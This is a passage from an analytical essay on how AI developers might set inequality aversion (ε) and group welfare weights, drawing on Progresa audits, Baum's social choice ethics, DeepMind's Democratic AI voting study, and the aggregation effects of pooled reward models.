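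To separate these explanations, Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much different households gained. Administrators had randomly chosen 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to start in 2000, so the researchers could use the later villages to estimate what would have happened without the payments. They measured effects on consumption, sick days and missed school days in 6,642 households with children. They then searched for the welfare weights that best explained the ranking. For example, if two households have the same rank but one gains twice as much, its gains must count about half as much.

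Indigenous households ranked 47 percent higher than comparable households, but they gained so much more from the programme that the ranking implies a weight 11.7 percent lower than that of other households. Given the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 4 to 19 percent lower. The ranking alone would suggest that the programme favoured indigenous households. With equal weights, however, they would have received about four times the priority of others instead of about one and a half times.

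The officials may not have intended this. They built the score to predict which households had low incomes, using characteristics such as housing and language, and didn't rank households by how much they would gain. They may not have known that indigenous households would gain more. The method also assumes that any outcome left out of the analysis carried no weight in the programme's priorities. Some of its other results are hard to take literally. The best estimate implies a slightly positive value for a child's sick day, although the uncertainty is large enough that the value could be negative.

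For these reasons, the weights would make a poor target. A developer who copied them into a system for allocating aid would give indigenous families less weight, even though no one had argued that they deserve less. The weights also changed when the government adopted a new score in 2003. Under that score, the estimated weight on indigenous households was about 1.5 percent higher than on others, too small a difference to distinguish from equal treatment, and most of the extra weight on poorer households disappeared.

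The same results are much more useful as an audit, which is how Björkegren and colleagues describe their method. Officials who say they value all households equally can see that their ranking doesn't fit that claim, and they can change the ranking. With equal weights, average consumption would be about 2 percent higher, but children would be sick slightly more often, at 0.655 days a month instead of 0.637. An audit can also use the public's views as the standard. In a 2021 survey of 315 Mexican residents, the answers implied a weight about 6 percent lower on indigenous households, but the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with equal weights. The revised version, *What Do Policies Value?* (2025), still separates who benefits from who is preferred.

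A power mean with equal weights couldn't have revealed the result for indigenous households, because it treats people with the same level of benefit alike. A developer who audits an AI system should therefore estimate weights for particular groups as well as ε. Suppose a system chooses policy A over policy B, and A gives the first group 3 fewer units of reward than B but gives the second group 4 more. The choice fits fixed group weights only if a unit for the first group counts less than 4/3 as much as a unit for the second. This calculation uses only differences in reward, so adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the result, but both groups' rewards must still be measured in the same units.

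## Who decides under each method

For anyone who worries about developers' power over users, the main attraction of calibrating ε is that the developer can say the public chose the number. But people vote for parties and laws, not values of ε, so somebody has to work out the number, and there are many ways to do it.

### The choices inside a calibrated number

Economists have often defended the descriptive approach to discounting as democratic because it uses society's views instead of the analyst's. Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that this defence fails because nobody can describe society's view without first deciding whose views to include (standing), how to measure them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). An economist who takes the discount rate from market interest rates has already made all three decisions by counting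 only people alive today, inferring their views from their trades, and weighting those views by dollars. Another economist could survey the same people and weight each person equally, which would be just as descriptive but could produce a different rate.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) applies this analysis to AI systems that take their values from society. Designers can't leave the three decisions to the system, because it has to start by consulting some group, and the designers pick that group. Baum compares this to how American women first gained suffrage through the votes of men.

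A developer that offers one shared model in the United States, Britain and Kenya has to decide whether paying customers, all users, or everyone the model affects should have a say in ε. A person's reward can count in the welfare function even if nobody asks for that person's view of ε. Baum illustrates the difference with self-driving cars. A car that learns from its passengers how fast to drive leaves out the preferences of people exposed to its pollution, and one study found that self-driving cars' energy efficiency varied by 13 percent depending on their programming. Children are another hard case, since about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. People may also lose their say only because data is missing. If the developer can find detailed tax records for the United States and Britain but not for Kenya, Kenyans will have no influence on ε, although nobody argued for excluding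 them.

Measurement leaves as much room for choice. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future. The discount rates ranged from −6 percent to infinity, and he attributes much of the spread to differences in method. People also act against their own opinions. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that recorded her driving would copy her speed, while a car that asked how she thought she should drive would save energy. A designer could defend either method as following her real view, but choosing the one with the better result is the kind of ethical decision that consulting her was supposed to avoid.

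If the developer infers inequality aversion from government policy, the result also depends on the choice of policy instrument and year. Tax and foreign-aid policies give different estimates, and American tax weights differ between 1980 and 2010. Using several countries adds another difficulty, because the same year may fall just before a tax reform in one country and just after one in another.

Saving behaviour varies even more. When Dietz and colleagues wrote in 2008, saving rates ran from about zero in the United States to over 50 percent in China. In the simple economy that Dasgupta used to criticise Stern, with capital returning 4 percent and δ at 0.1 percent, a saving rate of 50 percent implies an η of about 2. The British rate of 15 percent implies 6.5, and no finite η fits a rate of zero. These figures would be a poor guide to ε in any case, but they show how much an estimate can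 depend on the country a researcher studies.

### Combining several countries' values

Even with one agreed estimate of ε for each country, the developer still has to combine them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimates are 0.1 for the United States, 0.5 for Britain and 1.2 for Kenya, that everyone in a country shares its value, and that 90 percent of users are American, 5 percent British and 5 percent Kenyan. Policy A (rewards of 1 and 9) ranks higher when ε is below about 0.26, and policy B (rewards of 4 and 5) ranks higher when ε is above it.

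| How the developer combines the estimates | ε | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three countries equally | 0.6 | B |
| Average over all users | 0.18 | A |
| Take the median user | 0.1 | A |
| Average all users' welfare weights, then convert back to ε | 0.31 | B |

For the last row, the developer asks how much more an extra unit counts for a group at 1 than for a group at 9. It counts about 1.2 times as much at the American value, 3 times at the British and 14 times at the Kenyan. The average over users is about 2, equivalent to an ε of 0.31. The Kenyan value has more influence here because weights grow faster than ε does.

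All four methods use the same facts and differ only in how they distribute influence. Counting countries equally resembles the American Senate, where each state has two members whatever its population. Baum notes that the Senate's designers wanted to protect small states, and that a strict rule of one vote per person can leave minorities unprotected from a majority. An estimate from tax law also reflects the unequal influence of rich and poor people on that law. The developer could avoid combining the countries by training a separate model for each, but that costs more and doesn't help when one decision affects people in several countries.

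Baum concluded in 2009 that the descriptive and prescriptive approaches, as economists commonly use them, are equally descriptive and equally prescriptive. He is right that both require value judgements, but this doesn't mean that both give the developer equal power. The four methods in the table produce values between 0.1 and 0.6, whereas a developer free to argue for any number could choose 0 or 10. If the tipping point were 2, all four methods would select the same policy. In the 2020 paper, Baum accepts that consulting society can reduce how much designers impose their own views.

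A developer could further reduce its own discretion by publishing the country, year, instrument and method of combination before doing the calculation. A developer who tries several combinations and keeps the most convenient one has much the same power as the planner Nordhaus criticized, and is harder to detect.

Other people can also influence a calibrated number. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias an AI system that copies them. Suppose five users report ε values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average is 0.22, so the developer chooses policy A. If the last user wants policy B and reports 2 instead of 0.4, the average rises to 0.54 and the developer switches. The median stays at 0.2, so exaggerating would not work if the developer used the median.

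*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about the choices a model makes in use. In the paper's setting, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences if each choice between two answers is settled by a vote that ignores how strongly people prefer one. But inequality aversion depends on how much people gain or lose, so a developer who uses such a vote to prevent misreporting gives up information needed to apply any ε.

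Only some attempts to change society's values are objectionable. A campaign that persuades people to care more about the poor would raise a later estimate of ε, and so would a campaign of lies. Baum thinks developers need ethics to tell good influence from bad, and governance to act on the difference. A developer who calibrates ε to avoid ethical argument would therefore still need it to decide which changes in public opinion to follow.

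### Who would make an ethical choice

Ethical argument doesn't determine who gets to choose either. In his analysis of discounting, Baum separates an elitist version of the prescriptive approach, in which only the people running the analysis have a say, from a populist one, which counts the preferences of present and future people in proportion to their strength. The populist version gives every unit of preference the same weight. If a developer's rewards measured preference strength, this would amount to setting ε at 0, so whoever chose the more inclusive-sounding version would already have chosen the level of inequality aversion.

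Someone also has to decide whose benefit counts. Baum points out that a utilitarian designer must choose whether to include future generations, and whether to include AI systems, which people could copy until they outnumbered everyone else. He thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the designer consults society.

The developer's staff know the most about the system. They can find the tipping points, and they know whether a reward of zero is meaningful. But they work for a company that may earn much more from one group of users than from another. Baum adds that people in AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

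Outside ethicists have spent more time on the moral question. Dietz and colleagues say that if careful thought can find answers to ethical questions, moral philosophers' views might deserve extra weight. But they also note that the best judge need not be the one who decides. An accountant may know better than a family how to spend the family's money, but has no right to spend it. Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose argument that having children is wrong implies that humanity should die out. Whoever appoints the ethicists also has considerable power, since appointing a utilitarian nearly settles the choice of ε.

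A regulator can have a public mandate, and voters or courts can overrule it. It can also bind every company at once, so that no developer loses business by protecting an unprofitable group. Some governments already publish official weights for cost-benefit analysis, which a regulator could use as a starting point. But a regulator's mandate applies only within its own country. If Britain required an ε of at least 1 and another country required 0, a developer choosing between policies A and B couldn't satisfy both countries with one model.

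The remaining candidate is the public, with help from philosophers. Dietz and colleagues compare ethics with the valuation of biodiversity. Some economists thought biologists should do the valuing because ordinary people couldn't judge how ecosystems work. A 1993 panel that included Kenneth Arrow recommended that experts inform ordinary people, who would then give their own valuations. Dietz and colleagues suggest a similar process for ethical questions, in which philosophers inform and support the public, whose views are then combined. Citizens' assemblies already work in a similar way.

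This proposal falls between the two methods. The result still comes from what people say, as in a survey, but participants hear moral arguments first and may change their minds. It probably works best if participants judge outcomes, such as rewards of 1 and 9 against 4 and 5, because few people have a view about an exponent. The weak point is the briefing, because the people who select the information can influence the answer, as Lockwood and Weinzierl's experiment with tax facts suggests. Participants may still disagree at the end. Millner and Heal review methods for combining rival ethical views, but somebody would have to choose one of them too.

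### Votes in DeepMind's investment game

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind let people's votes shape a rule for sharing money. Groups of four played an online investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent, and kept the rest. A rule then divided the fund among them, and their earnings affected how much real money they took home.

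The researchers tested three standard rules. Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the richest contributes 5, and the others contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
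| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train simulated players that imitated how people contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had been the strongest competitor in a simulated tournament. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the resulting rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they gave, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half.

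New players then tried the AI's rule and one of its rivals for ten rounds each, and voted. The AI's rule won 66 percent of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 61 percent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 percent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games, players showed no reliable preference between the AI's rule and the liberal egalitarian one. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The AI's rule won about 63 percent of the votes against them.

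Players voted only on which rule their group would use for four more rounds, and a rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes. They did not vote on a value of ε, on which rules should compete, or on whether winning votes was the right goal. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that researchers chose the competing rules, and consider this one way humans keep control. They also reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep the final say over policy.

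They claim that their method relieves researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, of the burden of choosing an objective. Baum's analysis suggests that researchers still shape the objective by choosing whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. In this case, paid participants in Britain and the United States voted after 30 rounds of play, ten of them practice, and each vote counted equally.

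Equal votes can also produce a result that is worse at every degree of inequality aversion. Suppose four people have rewards of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and a proposal would change these to 1, 5, 5 and 5. If everyone votes for their own reward, the proposal wins by three votes to one. Yet the total falls from 22 to 16, the lowest reward falls from 4 to 1, and the power mean falls at every ε from zero upwards. Voters who cared about the person losing 9 might reject the proposal, but the voting rule does not require them to consider anyone else's reward.

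Koster and colleagues recognise this danger of majority tyranny but consider it less acute in their game because, as with real incomes, the disadvantaged outnumber the rich. The rich player's best protection was the power to withhold money. The researchers trained a second rule on simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings, and in unequal games it paid mainly the three poorer players. When humans played under this rule, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. In votes between the two rules, 57 percent went to the one trained on human behaviour. A minority of a chatbot's users rarely has similar power, because the model works just as well for everyone else if they leave.

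### Aggregation by default

A developer who pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, as is standard, may never ask who should decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that pooling largely sidesteps the question of how to combine people's preferences, and they cite several studies in which it had undesirable effects, such as giving minority groups less weight. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, similarly describe work on value alignment as often combining people's views implicitly or indirectly. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum.)

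Pooling is not equivalent to setting ε = 0. Suppose 80 percent of users prefer answer 1 by one unit of reward, the other 20 percent prefer answer 2 by five units, and each user compares the two answers once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group picks answer 1 about 73 percent of the time, and the smaller group almost never does. Answer 1 is therefore chosen in about 59 percent of all comparisons, and the fitted model gives it the higher reward. But for every 100 users, choosing answer 1 over answer 2 gives the larger group 80 more units in total and the smaller group 100 fewer. If the units are comparable, even a plain utilitarian would choose answer 2.

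This happens because people with a fairly strong preference already pick their favourite nearly every time, so a stronger preference has little further effect on the comparisons. Answer 2 has the higher total as soon as the smaller group makes up more than 17 percent of users, but the pooled model doesn't switch to it until that group supplies about 32 percent of the comparisons. The outcome therefore depends on whom the developer recruits to give feedback.

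Influence can also depend on how much input each person gives. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a small group taught it to produce obscenities by talking to it repeatedly. Baum thinks that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. Microsoft chose to let the chatbot learn this way, even if nobody there believed that the most persistent users deserved the most influence. A developer who pools feedback has likewise chosen a rule for combining it, perhaps without noticing.

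Wojtowicz and colleagues offer developers the explicit alternative of maximising total benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose. They measure each person's benefit relative to choosing at random between two answers, so adding a constant to all the rewards changes nothing. If the rewards in policies A and B are measured this way, requiring at least 2 for every group excludes A, while requiring at least 0.5 allows A, which is then chosen because its total is higher. Someone still has to choose the limit, which has much the same effect as ε but may be easier to explain to the people it protects.

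### Consent, accountability, revision and minorities

People who vote for a tax law are not agreeing to let a chatbot use it to weigh users' interests. A defender of calibration can reply that no method will get everyone's consent, and that people have at least had some say in the laws they live under. A defender of ethical choice can reply that users who know the chosen value and the reasons for it can refuse to use the system. This is a good answer for a chatbot with competitors, but not for someone whose government uses an AI system to decide who receives benefits.

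Developers are also accountable for different things under each method. Critics can repeat the calculation behind a calibrated value, which makes errors easier to find, but the developer can answer complaints by pointing to that calculation, despite having chosen the data. A developer who argues for a value on ethical grounds has to defend the value itself, so it is easier to know whom to blame if the value is bad.

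When the public's views change, a developer who calibrates ε to them can repeat the estimate, while one who chose ε by ethical argument has to reopen the argument. This may be an advantage if the public has changed its mind because of a scare or a dishonest campaign. But a chosen value can also be too easy to revise. Managers might lower ε after a complaint from their largest customer and find a moral argument for it afterwards.

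Repeated calibration also becomes circular if officials follow the system's advice. Suppose a developer sets ε at 0.5 from health officials' past decisions, and the officials then follow the system for five years. A new estimate from those five years will again be close to 0.5, even if the officials would by now have chosen differently on their own. The developer would mistake the system's behaviour for the public's view. To avoid this, some officials would have to keep making decisions without the system, or the developer would have to ask people directly.

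Minorities have reason to distrust both methods. If most people care little about inequality, an accurate estimate of ε will give a badly served group little protection. Some people may even want a disliked group to do worse. Harsanyi thought that preferences based on sadism, envy or malice should not count, but a developer who excludes them is no longer just measuring what people want. A developer who chooses ε by argument can give a badly served group more protection, but may not notice that the group exists.

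A defender of calibration could answer that societies have also passed laws to protect minorities, and that a developer should copy those laws as well as the tax system. Koster and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare possible limits on their vote-maximising system to countries' legal protections. A defender of ethical choice could answer that minorities often needed such laws because the majority mistreated them, and that someone had to argue against prevailing opinion to get them passed. Neither answer helps a group that the law doesn't yet protect and that has no advocate where the developer makes its decisions.
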